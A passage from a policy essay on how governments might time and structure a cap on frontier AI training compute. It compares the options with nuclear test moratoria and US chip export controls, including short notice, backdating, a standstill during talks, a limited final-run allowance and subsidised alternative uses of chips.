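Governments could give very little notice. Mitterrand's sudden halt to nuclear testing left the French laboratories no time to rush through more tests, and the American chip rules of October 2023 took effect immediately, which stopped Nvidia from rushing out its orders. Grunewald and Akula recommend giving minimal warning of future export controls, even if allies have not fully agreed to them.

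An international compute cap would be harder to keep secret, since several governments would have to negotiate it and legislatures would debate it in public. The United States signalled its memory controls for nine months, and American planners expected a testing halt long before Eisenhower announced one. A surprise limit also leaves work unfinished. France tested in 1995 partly to carry out a warhead test that the 1992 halt had prevented, so very short notice may replace a rush before the limit with a rebound after it.

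Backdating the rule on old models could achieve some of the same effect without secrecy. Models finished by the day of the announcement would stay legal, but those finished during the notice period would not. However, developers would start hurrying at the first rumour of an announcement. They might also challenge the rule in court, since it would penalise work that was legal when they did it.

Another option is a standstill during the talks, in which developers agree not to start any run larger than those they have already done. Kennedy made a similar promise in June 1963, not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests, but it was easy to keep so soon after a large test series. A standstill would also have its own start date, so developers could rush to start larger runs before it took effect. It would hold developers in their current ranking while the talks lasted, and if China honours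 it less strictly than the United States does, it could lead to the loss of ground to authoritarian governments that Carlsmith fears.

A cap could instead leave developers a limited allowance, such as one last registered run with a maximum size and compulsory safety tests. They would then have less reason to rush to finish all their runs before the deadline. The 1992 American law allowed 15 tests, and Clinton used none of them. AI Impacts makes the related suggestion of raising the ceiling gradually instead of ending it all at once, which should also reduce the rebound. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, considers limiting the capability of the AI systems that companies may use to automate AI research, and this limit could also rise over time.

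People may come to see an allowance as an entitlement, as some of Clinton's officials did with the 15 tests. An allowance also favours companies with enough chips to use it, and the last permitted run could be the dangerous one.

Finally, governments could make the banned activity easier to give up. Funding for simulation helped the American weapons laboratories accept the end of testing. Under a compute cap, companies could use their chips to serve customers, do safety research or train small specialised models, and governments could pay for some of this work. Developers would expect to lose less from the cap if they had other good uses for their chips and staff.

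But a substitute can keep the restricted work going in another form. France's simulation programme helped it produce two new warheads after it stopped testing. Carlsmith points out that research into better AI algorithms is harder to monitor than access to compute, and that each improvement makes any chips outside the limit more powerful. Companies that earned well from their existing models could also keep buying chips and be ready for a very large training run as soon as the cap ended.
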